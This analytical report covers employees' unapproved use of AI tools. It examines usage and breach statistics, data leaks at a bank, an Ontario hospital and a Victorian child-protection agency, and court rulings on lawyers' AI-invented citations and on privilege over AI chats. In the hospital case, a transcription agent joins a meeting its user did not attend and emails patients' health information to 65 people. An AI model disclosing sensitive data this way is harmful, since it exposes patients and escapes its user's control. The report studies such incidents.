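The 47% is a share of conversations, which can be very different from a share of people. The average user in the LayerX data had 36 conversations, while the top 5% had at least 144 each. The top 5% therefore had at least a fifth of all the conversations (5% × 144 ÷ 36), so their choice of account strongly affects the figure.

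More than 60% of ChatGPT conversations took place on personal accounts, compared with about 9% for the version of Copilot included with Microsoft's office software and 2% for Gemini Enterprise.

Netskope's figure for personal accounts is also 47%, but the match with Akamai's is a coincidence because the two companies counted different things. Netskope's figure is the share of users who used personal accounts, either exclusively or alongside company-approved tools, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*.

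Netskope also reported that the average organisation recorded 223 AI-related data policy violations a month, more than double the previous year's number, and that the top quarter recorded 2,100. The 223 is probably the median, with half of organisations below it. It cannot be the mean, because if a quarter of organisations had 2,100 violations each, they alone would bring the mean to 525. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* describes the 223 as incidents of users sending sensitive data to AI apps. That is right only if Netskope left out attempts that its software blocked, since a blocked attempt violates policy but sends no data.

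Estimates of how many people use AI vary between monitoring systems. In the LayerX data, 18% of users wrote a prompt in a given week and 30% in a given month. The share for a 15-day period should lie between those, at least 15 points below Verizon's 45%. One likely reason is that Verizon counted access to an AI platform, while LayerX counted only people who typed something. The monitored companies also differ. The gap is a reason not to treat the 45% as a precise measurement.

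### What IBM's 43% is a share of

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study covers only organisations that have suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, interviews people at these organisations who know about the breach, and IBM sponsors the work, analyses the data and publishes the results. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The study is another survey, of managers and security staff, although articles often quote it alongside network records. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* points out that IBM sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour.

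According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% in 2025 to 43%. Writers disagree about whether the 43% is a share of security incidents (Cybersecurity Dive) or of all security breaches (Callahan, *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*).

In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a chart headed "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" shows that 20% of breached organisations answered yes, 69% answered no, and 11% were unsure. The 43% figure updates that 20%, so it almost certainly means that 43% of the 602 organisations, or about 259, answered yes.

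An organisation could truthfully answer yes even if the shadow AI incident had nothing to do with its breach. The 2025 report is unclear on this point. One passage says organisations suffered a breach "due to" such incidents, while another says the incidents accounted for 20% of breaches. This may be why Canale and Soulis described the same finding in two ways.

Other answers in the study suggest that many of these incidents did not compromise data. In the 2025 study, only 44% of the organisations with a shadow AI incident reported that it compromised data. In 2026, according to Emerging Europe, 49% of the incidents led to data loss or compromise. Multiplying these rates by the share of breached organisations that had a shadow AI incident shows that the share where such an incident compromised data rose from about 9% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

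The study cannot show whether growing use of AI caused the rise, though that is an obvious explanation. Ponemon selects a new sample each year by judgement, not at random, so the two percentages describe different organisations and have no valid margin of error. Respondents may also have become better at recognising shadow AI as the term spread. More systematic searching does not seem to be the reason, since the rate of regular audits for unsanctioned AI fell from 34% to 29%.

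The rarity of those audits also casts doubt on the answers of the 69% who said no in 2025. Only 37% of the organisations had an AI governance policy, and 34% of those regularly checked for unapproved AI, so about 13% of all the organisations did both. Many of the others may have answered no only because nobody had noticed anything.

In 2026, 68% of the organisations had no governance policy in place to manage AI or detect shadow AI, up from 63%. The increase came from organisations still writing a policy, whose share rose from 22% to 33%. The share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%.

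### Why a sample of breached firms cannot give the risk

In the study, 43% of breached organisations had a shadow AI incident. This figure cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, because the study included no organisations that avoided a breach.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospitals, 100 had a breach in a year, and 43 of those 100 also had a shadow AI incident. To tell whether these incidents are associated with a higher risk of a breach, we would also need to know how many of the other 900 hospitals had a shadow AI incident.

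| Hospitals with a shadow AI incident, out of 1,000 | Breach rate among them | Breach rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% (43 of 100) | 6% (57 of 900) |
| 430 | 10% (43 of 430) | 10% (57 of 570) |
| 700 | 6% (43 of 700) | 19% (57 of 300) |

The same 43% is consistent with a sevenfold higher risk, no difference, or a much lower risk. A much lower risk would be odd but possible, for instance if hospitals with good security teams were better at both spotting shadow AI and preventing breaches. Even the sevenfold higher risk in the first row would not prove that shadow AI caused breaches, because badly run hospitals might have more of both. Verizon prints a similar warning about its own breach data in an appendix by the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches Verizon recorded, but this does not mean that any given organisation has a 48% chance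 of a ransomware attack.

### The extra 670,000 dollars

The most quoted cost figure comes from IBM's 2025 study, which found that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of shadow AI than at those with low levels or none. IBM describes shadow AI as having "added" this amount, but the study only compares two groups of organisations that may differ in other ways. Those with a lot of shadow AI may be larger, hold more data or have weaker security in general, and any of these could make a breach more expensive.

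The same report contains a second, smaller figure of about $200,000, which is the difference between the average cost of breaches involving a shadow AI incident ($4.63 million) and the average for all breaches ($4.44 million). IBM tested shadow AI and 29 other factors one at a time, without adjusting for the others.

IBM's published tables allow a check on one of the other factors, where the organisation stored the stolen data. Breaches cost an average of $5.05 million when the data was spread across several environments, $4.68 million when it was in the public cloud, $4.01 million when it was on the organisation's own premises and $3.90 million when it was in a private cloud. Shadow AI breaches more often involved the two most expensive locations (62%, compared with 52% overall). Applying the average cost for each location to the shadow AI mix gives about $4.53 million, some $80,000 more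 than for the overall mix. Storage alone could therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the $190,000 gap between the average shadow AI breach ($4.63 million) and the average for all breaches ($4.44 million). But shadow AI may be the reason some of that data was in the cloud, in which case storage would be part of how it raises costs. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it gives a bank no grounds to expect that getting rid of shadow AI would save $670,000 on its next breach.

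In 2026, breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The Ponemon study's averages for health care ($6.64 million) and finance ($6.29 million) cover breaches of every kind, not just those involving shadow AI. Ponemon extrapolates all these estimates from interviews rather than company accounts.

### What these records miss, and how they compare with surveys

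Monitoring misses staff's use of AI on their own phones and laptops, away from the employer's network. This gap could be large in health care, since the Swedish doctors studied by Petersson and colleagues mostly used ChatGPT on their own accounts and devices. It can also make a strict employer look better than it is. If a hospital blocks ChatGPT on its computers and staff switch to their phones, its logs will show a fall in shadow AI. A small law firm with no monitoring software will not appear in the data at all.

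The logs also record nothing after the text leaves the device, so they do not show whether a client or patient was harmed. Verizon's 858,440 events could include many serious disclosures or very few. In IBM's interviews, which cover consequences, about a fifth of the organisations with a shadow AI incident in 2026 reported paying a regulatory fine, according to Baker Donelson. But these organisations had all suffered a breach, so they were far more likely than others to be fined.

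Monitoring and surveys give surprisingly similar estimates of how common shadow AI is. Judging by Verizon's figures, about 30% of employees regularly use AI through non-corporate accounts on company devices. Judging by the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, about 32% have used AI against their employer's policy. The similarity is partly luck, because the first figure counts accounts over about two weeks in 2025, while the second counts any past breach of policy that people remembered and admitted. Still, both figures make it unlikely that only a small minority of employees use shadow AI.

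Surveys and network logs disagree more about AI use in general. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 73% of employees used AI at work at least occasionally. LayerX recorded only 48% of users writing a prompt, even over the longest period it measured. If embarrassment about AI were the main problem with surveys, the logs should show more use than people admit. The survey figure may be higher because it includes use on personal phones and AI features inside other software, or because online panels attract people who like new technology. The simplest way to find out would be to survey the people whose devices were recorded, but neither Akamai nor Verizon reports having done so.

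## Reported leaks of customer and patient data

A few published cases show what happened to people's data after it left the employer, which network logs do not. Most became public because a company had to inform its investors or a public authority investigated. The best-known early leak was at Samsung in spring 2023, when engineers put confidential source code and the contents of an internal meeting into ChatGPT. The company soon restricted such tools. The leaked information was Samsung's own, but information leaked from banks, hospitals and care services usually belongs to other people, who had no say in where it went.

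### Community Bank, May 2026

Community Bank, which has branches in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia, learned on 5 May 2026 that customers' non-public information had gone into an AI application it had not authorised. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, judged the incident material on 7 May. US securities rules therefore required it to tell investors, which it did on 11 May. According to the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the information included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first filing of its kind to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool rather than an outside attack.

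The company said the incident was material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. Customers could still reach their accounts, and the payment systems and core IT were unaffected. The company expected no material effect on its finances. It had brought in outside cybersecurity advisers, was in contact with regulators and was notifying customers.

In its filing, which is a few paragraphs long, the company did not name the application or say how many customers were affected. It called the incident "internal" without mentioning an employee, and said it was still investigating the scope and root cause. Wilson Sonsini, working from public information, wrote that a bank employee was "presumably" responsible.

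Four weeks later, on 8 June, Pape (2026) reported in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, that an employee had uploaded the data and that the bank said it had reached the vendor before a model could train on it. According to the fullest account, Tearsheet's *Why banks can't policy their way out of shadow AI*, the employee was preparing a presentation and uploaded a file of customer data through a personal account on a personal device, although the bank offered an approved AI tool. Tearsheet also reported that the vendor deleted the data without training on it. These details presumably come from the bank as well, and no regulator or court has published findings confirming them.

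If the account is right, the deletion helps, but it deals with only one of the risks. A thief can use a Social Security number and a date of birth to open credit in someone else's name, but would need the file itself rather than a model trained on it. Until the vendor deleted the file, it was on an outside company's servers under whatever terms the employee had accepted. It is unclear how long the file was there, because Tearsheet dates the upload to May but CB Financial Services disclosed only the day the bank found out.

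The published accounts do not describe how a file of Social Security numbers got onto the employee's personal device. The employee may have emailed the file home, copied it to a private cloud folder or opened the bank's systems from the device. In any of these cases, before any AI tool was involved, customer data was already accessible from a device the bank may not have controlled. Blocking chatbots on office laptops alone would not have prevented this leak, but restricting where staff can download customer files might have.

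It is also unclear how the bank found out. Monitoring software on its own laptops would not have recorded an upload from a private device. Perhaps a record of the file leaving the bank's systems prompted questions, a colleague saw the presentation, or the employee admitted it. It would help other banks to know whether a control worked or the bank found out by chance.

### What followed at the bank

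The financial effect looks small so far. CB Financial Services (2026) did not mention the leak in its results for the quarter ending 30 June. Its running costs rose by $378,000 from the previous quarter to $10.4 million, which it attributed to new banking platforms and staff health benefits. Savings balances fell by about 2%, to roughly their December level, so ordinary depositors did not obviously leave in large numbers. Spending on contracted services was $54,000 higher than a year earlier because of outsourced information security, but the company did not link this to the leak.

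The company's pre-tax profit for the quarter was $5.1 million, less than the average cost of $5.39 million that IBM reported for breaches involving shadow AI in 2026. The company may still face some costs, especially from litigation, but IBM's average includes much larger organisations and is not a reliable forecast for a small bank.

Several plaintiffs' law firms announced investigations soon after the filing. CohenMalad's *CB Financial Services, Inc. Data Breach*, for instance, invites customers who received a breach notice to ask for a free review of their eligibility for compensation. Such pages advertise for clients and do not show that anyone has sued. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit, a regulatory penalty or the number of customers affected.

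Community Bank's liability in a lawsuit could grow with the number of people in the file, because some states allow fixed damages per person without proof of harm, according to Wilson Sonsini. Many states also require a company to notify the attorney general or another authority, so officials may already know the number. The firm expects claims of this kind to depend on whether the employer had reasonable AI policies, enforced them and backed them with technical controls. Having an approved tool would probably help the bank show that its policies were reasonable, but it would help much less in showing that the bank enforced them or had technical controls.

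### A notetaker at an Ontario hospital

A doctor who left a hospital in Ontario, Canada, in June 2023 stayed on the invitation list for its hepatology rounds, a recurring online meeting where physicians discuss patients with liver disease. The invitation went to his personal email address, which, against hospital policy, he had used for work meetings. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool, on a personal device and gave it access to his calendar.

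The rounds were still on the doctor's calendar, and on 23 September 2024 the software automatically joined and recorded the meeting, which the doctor did not attend. Scassa reports in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that it then emailed a summary, with a link to the full transcript, to all 65 people on the invitation. Both documents contained sensitive health information about the seven patients the physicians had discussed.

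Scassa presumes that one or more of the recipients alerted the hospital. If so, the hospital learned of the recording only because the software emailed them its notes. If the tool had been set to send notes only to the account holder, it could have recorded the meeting without anyone on the list receiving an email. A participant might still have noticed an unfamiliar name among the attendees, but nobody seems to have stopped the recording that day.

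According to McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks*, the hospital cancelled the doctor's invitation and reported the breach to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, the province's privacy regulator, on 17 December 2024, 85 days after the meeting. The regulator's reply, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), is dated 27 October 2025, so the public learned of the case 13 months after it happened.

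DWW's *An Otter Disaster* attributes the leak to two security gaps: the doctor used a personal address, and he was not removed from the invitation when he left. Using the personal address breached policy, but leaving him on the invitation was the hospital's mistake, and the hospital had to answer to the commissioner under Ontario's health privacy law. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients* reports that the commissioner made several recommendations to the hospital. The article's headline is wrong about who received the information, since the emails went to the people invited to a doctors' meeting, not to patients.

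Many of the 65 recipients presumably worked on the rounds and could have heard the same discussion by attending, so the leak was probably smaller than it looks. The more serious disclosures were to Otter.ai, an outside company whose recording the hospital had not arranged, and to anyone on an outdated list who no longer had a reason to know about the patients.

This is a borderline example of shadow AI, because the doctor no longer worked for the hospital when he installed the tool and may not have known it would join the meeting. But any current employee who connects a private notetaker to a calendar that contains work meetings could cause the same kind of leak, without pasting a record or deciding to disclose one.

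### A child-protection report in Victoria

In the third case, from social care, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, and it was meant to help the court judge the risks to the child at home. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, examined the report in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

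The regulator found that the worker had entered personal and sensitive information about the family, and so had disclosed it to OpenAI without authority. The generated text also misrepresented evidence of risk to the child. Child protection staff had been told that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but the report cited the doll as a strength of the parents' care, an example of their providing "age-appropriate toys".

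The report showed signs of ChatGPT use, including language that did not fit the department's training and guidelines. The department, which employed the worker and runs child protection in the state, reported the incident to the regulator in December 2023. The regulator concluded that the errors had not changed what the department or the court decided about the child. It still treated them as serious because the report was meant to inform that decision and had played down the harm to the child.

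The regulator held the department responsible, even though a single worker had written the report. The department had general rules on privacy and technology use, but it had not taught staff about the risks of generative AI or restricted their access to it. The regulator found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. It issued a binding compliance notice requiring the department to block ChatGPT and a list of similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026.

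### How the cases compare

| | Community Bank | Ontario hospital | Victorian department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposed | Names, Social Security numbers and birth dates of customers | Health information about seven patients | Details of a child and family in a protection case |
| How it came to light | Not disclosed | Probably through the tool's own emails | Signs of ChatGPT in a court report |
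| Misuse by an outsider | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Effect on a record or decision | None reported | None reported | Errors in the report, but no change to the decision |
| Public outcome | Notices to customers, no known penalty | Recommendations | Binding notice to block tools |

In the two cases where the means of discovery is known or likely, people noticed something the tool had produced. There is no published report that software detected the data leaving in any of the three cases. The public record is probably unrepresentative, because a strange report or an unexpected email attracts attention, while colleagues have no reason to notice a good summary that a banker makes on a private phone. Many undiscovered disclosures may therefore involve tools that worked well.

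The absence of reported misuse is only partly reassuring, because victims may not be able to trace misuse to these leaks. If someone opens a credit card in a Community Bank customer's name next year, the customer will probably be unable to trace it to this file, since Social Security numbers leak from many places. Similarly, patients are unlikely to learn why an insurer or employer treated them differently. But nothing in these cases suggests that a criminal ever had the data. The known recipients were AI companies and, in Ontario, people on a hospital's own meeting list.

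Only the Victorian case shows damage to a record, and stronger privacy protection would not have prevented it. The worker could have removed every name, or used an enterprise account that barred training on the data, and the model's draft could still have misstated the doll's significance. Preventing the error required someone who knew the case to check the draft against the evidence. Courts have seen the same problem in lawyers' filings that cite invented cases.

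Employees can also disclose personal data by passing on an AI tool's output. In hey.paris' *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend*, a customer of Commonwealth Bank of Australia says another customer asked the bank for the phone number of Secretlab, a chair maker. An employee reportedly asked ChatGPT, possibly through a personal login, and passed on a number that belonged to a director of Secret Lab, an unrelated company that also banks there. This is one aggrieved customer's account, and no authority has confirmed it. If ChatGPT found the number on a public website, the bank did not leak it from its own files, but it still gave a stranger the wrong person's number. The employee may not have typed in anything confidential, in which case software that inspects outgoing text would have found nothing to flag.

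### What published cases cannot show

The well-documented Ontario breach shows that recording software with access to a user's calendar can join a meeting the user does not attend. Any hospital can check whether its invitation lists include people who have left. But a handful of cases cannot show how common such leaks are, because several things must happen before a leak becomes public.

Community Bank's leak became public because the bank discovered it, its parent company was listed on a stock exchange, and the company judged the incident material. If the employee had uploaded 20 customers' details instead of a large file, the company might have written to those customers and filed nothing with the securities regulator. A privately owned bank would not have had to make that filing. A law firm partnership might tell a client about a leak in a confidential letter, or not at all.

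Wilson Sonsini notes that names together with Social Security numbers and dates of birth can trigger US breach-notification laws. A private banker's note about a client's fear of bankruptcy could harm that client more, yet it may contain none of the identifiers those laws list. Public cases are therefore likely to over-represent leaks of identity numbers relative to leaks of the confidential notes that bankers, doctors and lawyers write every day.

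In interviews for IBM's 2026 study, 21% of breached organisations, or roughly 127, reported that a shadow AI incident had compromised data. Yet according to Wilson Sonsini, no company had filed a securities disclosure about unauthorised AI use before May 2026. The two counts are not directly comparable, since many of IBM's organisations were probably unlisted, outside the United States or dealing with small losses. Still, IBM's findings are very hard to reconcile with the idea that most cases are publicly known.

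After the court report in the Victorian case came to light, the department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs that staff might have used ChatGPT. It might never have reviewed those files without the one reported incident. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department's workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Neither number is a count of leaks, and unusual phrasing in a file does not prove that anyone used AI.

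The total number of leaks can't be estimated from the published cases, because no study has measured what share of shadow AI leaks employers detect or what share of those they make public. If employers detect one leak in ten and make one in 20 of those public, each public case represents 200 leaks (1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05)). If they detect half and make half of those public, each represents four. Both rates probably differ between a listed bank with a security team and a small medical practice.

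The same problem will affect any attempt to infer a trend from the number of reported cases. Wilson Sonsini now advises companies to add unauthorised AI use to their incident plans and to practise deciding whether such an incident is material. If companies follow that advice, more of them will recognise and disclose these leaks, and the number of reported cases could rise even if employees leak less.

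## Court decisions on lawyers' use of AI

Judges can question the people who used an AI tool and must explain their conclusions, so judgments show who was at fault more clearly than company announcements do. Most cases about lawyers and AI concern false citations, references to judgments that do not exist or do not support the point being made. A smaller number concern whether an opponent may read someone's AI chats. One British immigration case involves both issues.

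### Two solicitors at the Upper Tribunal

In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), usually called *Munir*, three Upper Tribunal judges considered whether to report two lawyers to their regulators. ("UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, not the country.) The judges decided the case in November 2025.

Tahir Mohammed of TMF Immigration Lawyers cited a Court of Appeal case called *Horleston*, which does not exist. The reference number he gave belongs to a dispute about equal pay. He first told the tribunal "unequivocally" that nobody had used a language model to draft the document. After checking his browsing history he was less sure, and at the hearing his best guess was that he had clicked on the "AI Mode" of a Google search without realising. The judges tried Google's AI themselves, and its answers attributed *Horleston* to several different panels of real judges. They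 made no referral only because Mohammed had already reported himself.

Mohammed also told the judges that he had put client emails and Home Office decision letters into ChatGPT to improve or summarise them. His firm's policy ruled out AI for legal arguments, but he said the firm occasionally used it for administrative tasks such as summarising decision letters. The firm apparently accepted this kind of use, although the uploads worried the judges. The false citation probably came from a tool he did not know he was using.

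The second lawyer, Zubair Rasheed of City Law Practice, acted for Fiza Munir, a Pakistani student whom the Home Office had refused permission to stay. Her claim cited four authorities with wrong or non-existent references. One was a garbled version of a decision by Judge Blundell, the judge reading the papers. Rasheed blamed a "part-time trainee", Waheed Malik. Under questioning he called Malik a "very junior caseworker", and then disclosed that Malik was his brother. He accepted that AI had generated the false citations.

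Rasheed, the firm's compliance officer, told the judges that his staff had no means of using AI. The judges pointed out that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. Rasheed had not checked his brother's draft before it went to the tribunal. He said another colleague, whom he could not identify, had completed the claim form and signed it in his name, and the spreadsheet meant to show who had worked on each case had no entry for this one. The tribunal referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

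The judges saw the case as mainly about supervision. Whether the errors were made by "a hapless trainee or by ChatGPT is really neither here nor there", they wrote, because a qualified lawyer has to check the document either way. They thought a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, because the supervisor has also failed to train the junior.

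They relied heavily on *Ayinde* [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin), a High Court decision of June 2025. A barrister argued that her false citations did not matter much because the legal principles were sound. The court replied that she had missed the point and could have checked the cases on a free public website. Rasheed made a similar argument, which also failed. Judge Blundell's order to Rasheed misnamed the case as *Ayinde v Hackney*, when the defendant was Haringey, but it gave the correct reference number, so a reader could still find the judgment, unlike the references in Munir's claim, which led to nothing or to something else.

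### Does ChatGPT put documents in the public domain?

After hearing about Mohammed's uploads, the judges added that putting client letters and decision letters into an "open source" AI tool such as ChatGPT is "to place this information ...", and therefore breaches confidentiality and waives legal privilege. They recommended "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot instead. This remark has attracted more attention than the rest of the decision.

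This remark was obiter, meaning that the decision did not depend on it, so later courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. The judges had to decide what to do about false citations, and nobody in either case was claiming privilege to withhold a document from an opponent. The judgment records no argument on the point, because Mohammed conceded that he had committed a data breach. The judges also described the consequences differently in the body of the judgment and in its summary. According to the body, a lawyer who does this needs to tell the regulator and would "be advised to consult" the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection authority. According to the summary, the conduct "might" justify a referral to the regulator and should be referred to the Commissioner in any event.

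The remark also gets the technology wrong. Open-source software has code that anyone can inspect and reuse, whereas ChatGPT is a commercial service that OpenAI runs on its own servers. Whether software is open source has little to do with confidentiality, because a firm that runs an open-source model on its own computers need not send client data to anyone. Slaughter and May's *Privilege and AI hallucinations* takes "open source" to mean tools that keep what users enter and train on it. That distinction is more sensible, but it doesn't match the products the judges named. People can use either product through a personal or an enterprise account, and the type of account matters more than the brand.

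Uploading a document to ChatGPT does not make it public. Other people cannot search a solicitor's chat history, so the Home Office would be no closer to reading the client's letters. Sending a file to a provider under its terms is more like storing it with a cloud company. According to Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026), lawyers once had similar fears about email and cloud storage, and US courts came to ask whether the lawyer had taken reasonable care. English law also allows a client to show a privileged document to an outsider in confidence without losing privilege against everyone else. It is hard to say whether a provider's consumer terms offer enough confidentiality for that, and the tribunal did not examine any terms.

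Another difficulty is that the Home Office wrote the decision letters, so a client could hardly claim privilege to stop it from seeing them. The letters may contain very sensitive facts, which makes them confidential, but only the emails in which Mohammed explained them to clients look like privileged advice.

Even so, the tribunal's practical advice was good. A lawyer can breach confidentiality without publishing anything, by sending a client's file to a company the client never agreed to. If the lawyer uses a personal plan, the provider's staff or a court may later read the file. The judges noted that immigration clients can be particularly vulnerable. A small firm will also find it much easier to keep client papers out of public chatbots than to study each provider's terms, and it loses little if it can use a contracted tool for the same summaries.

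Some law firms have treated the remark as settled law. Hill Dickinson's *One wrong click* says that the tribunal "held" this and that its conclusion "leaves little room for doubt". Wiggin added Claude to the tribunal's example, although the judges never mentioned it. Burges Salmon's *AI and privilege* is more careful, noting that the decision is primarily about supervision and duties to the court. DAC Beachcroft calls the comments "broader observations" but points out that no English court or tribunal had directly addressed the issue before. The lack of an earlier ruling makes the remark worth taking seriously, but a court that hears full argument on privilege could well decide differently.

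### American rulings on AI chats

US courts have decided the question in cases where it affected the result. They apply two separate protections. Attorney-client privilege, the American name for legal professional privilege, requires a confidential communication between client and lawyer for legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. Unlike privilege, it usually survives disclosure to an outsider, unless the disclosure makes the opponent substantially more likely to obtain the material.

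The best-known ruling is *United States v. Heppner*, by the New York federal judge Rakoff (2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to write reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of a criminal investigation. He later shared the reports with his lawyers, who conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. Prosecutors asked the judge for permission to read the copies the FBI had seized.

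Rakoff found that the chats lacked at least two of the three elements of privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, which alone was enough to defeat the claim. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and answers, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He cited the February 2025 policy, which predates Anthropic's move to opt-out training, so his point about training may be weaker than his point about disclosure.

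The remaining element, whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, was a closer call. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have acted as their agent, as an accountant can when a lawyer needs help to advise a client. But Heppner acted on his own, and giving the reports to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. In a footnote, Rakoff added that any privileged information Heppner got from his lawyers and typed into Claude had also lost its protection, as if he had told any other outsider. Rakoff also refused work-product protection, because the lawyers had not requested the reports and the reports did not reflect their strategy at the time.

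Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that it would also deny privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) criticizes the commentary more than the ruling, because the judge applied ordinary privilege rules and did not hold that using AI always waives privilege. An employer's approval would not necessarily have helped Heppner, because an enterprise contract can improve confidentiality but the chatbot is still not a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. If a trader asks the bank's approved chatbot whether a deal was lawful, the other side may be able to use the exchange as evidence.

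On the same day that Rakoff announced his ruling in court, Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite conclusion on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer for discrimination. She had started with a lawyer but was representing herself when the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Patti refused the demand. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*, he wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that if uploading text to one waived protection, hardly any modern drafting method would preserve it. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that he did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied.

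Later rulings have mostly favoured protection. Bressler's *The Warner and Morgan Courts Find a Pro Se Party's Conversations* reports that another federal court, in *Morgan v. V2X*, also protected a self-represented litigant's AI chats. In June 2026 the Texas Business Court considered the ChatGPT conversations of Kris Tate, a non-lawyer and the principal of a company in a commercial lawsuit. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the judge read the conversations in private, then ruled that such conversations can be work product under Texas rules if the person prepared them in anticipation of litigation.

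| Case | Who used the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | A defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | No privilege and no work-product protection |
| *Warner* | A plaintiff representing herself | Work-product protection |
| *Morgan* | A party without a lawyer | Work-product protection |
| *Tate Group* | A company's principal, not a lawyer | Can qualify as work product |
| *Munir* (UK) | A solicitor with clients' documents | A remark that uploading waives privilege |

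In *Heppner*, Rakoff rejected both privilege and work-product protection, openly disagreeing with an earlier New York decision that had extended work-product protection to material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. Security Boulevard is therefore only partly right that *Heppner* and *Warner* are compatible because the first was about privilege and the second about work product. The two results can still both stand if a person without a lawyer counts as her own lawyer for work-product purposes. *Tate Group* is harder to reconcile with *Heppner* in principle, although it applied a Texas civil rule and *Heppner* was a federal criminal case.

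None of the American users in these cases was a lawyer who had pasted a client's confidential information into an unapproved chatbot. Under the reasoning in *Warner*, such a lawyer's own litigation notes would probably keep work-product protection, because sharing them with an AI provider does not disclose them to the opponent. The client's privileged emails seem less likely to stay protected. But privilege belongs to the client, and a client whose lawyer uploaded the emails without permission has a better argument than Heppner, who chose to share the information himself.

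Using the wrong AI tool can also breach a court order. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes a judge's order barring "open-loop" AI for all material the parties exchanged and requiring secure, closed systems. Smith wrote it for Everlaw, which sells AI tools for reviewing such material. Under such an order, a paralegal who put the other side's documents into a personal chatbot would defy the court as well as the firm.

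Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a US judge treated the prompts an expert witness's team had used to choose her documents as part of the basis for her opinions, so the other side was entitled to them. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. If a team member writes such prompts in a personal account, the firm has no logs of its own to produce.

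### User, signatory, supervisor and firm

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, is the most detailed published account of how blame is divided within a firm. The law firm Butler Snow was defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner. In May 2025, Johnson's side noticed false citations in two of the firm's motions. The motions contained five, all from ChatGPT.

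Matthew Reeves, a partner, had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points and added them to a colleague's drafts without looking them up. He had first used ChatGPT for personal questions and later for background on witnesses. Since June 2023 the firm had required anyone using such a tool for legal research to get written permission from a practice group leader first and to check the results in full. Reeves admitted that he knew about the restriction and broke it. Judge Anna Manasco found his conduct so reckless that it amounted to bad faith.

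William Cranford, who drafted, signed and filed the motions, did not know that Reeves had used AI. He checked Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors but not the citations, because he did not normally check cases that his supervisors added. The judge did not excuse him, reasoning that anyone who signs a motion vouches for it and that even a spot check would have exposed the problem.

William Lunsford led the practice group and allowed his name to go on both motions. He approved one within about fifteen minutes without examining its legal authorities, and he did not read the other. The judge faulted him for assuming someone else had checked the authorities and for running a team in which nobody was required to check them. She was also troubled that he had asked to miss the hearing within hours of learning about it.

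The judge publicly reprimanded all three men, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, they also had to give the order to their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. She released two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions. One was an associate who had only been copied on emails, and Cranford had added the other's name by mistake. A lawyer's name on a document was therefore not enough for a sanction unless the lawyer had some responsibility for its contents.

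The judge released Butler Snow too, because she found that it had acted reasonably before and after the incident. The firm had warned its lawyers about invented material two years earlier, and afterwards it paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in its lawyers' other filings. A team of 28 lawyers did the review and found no more fabrications. The Victorian child-protection department, which the regulator held responsible, had not given its staff such a warning.

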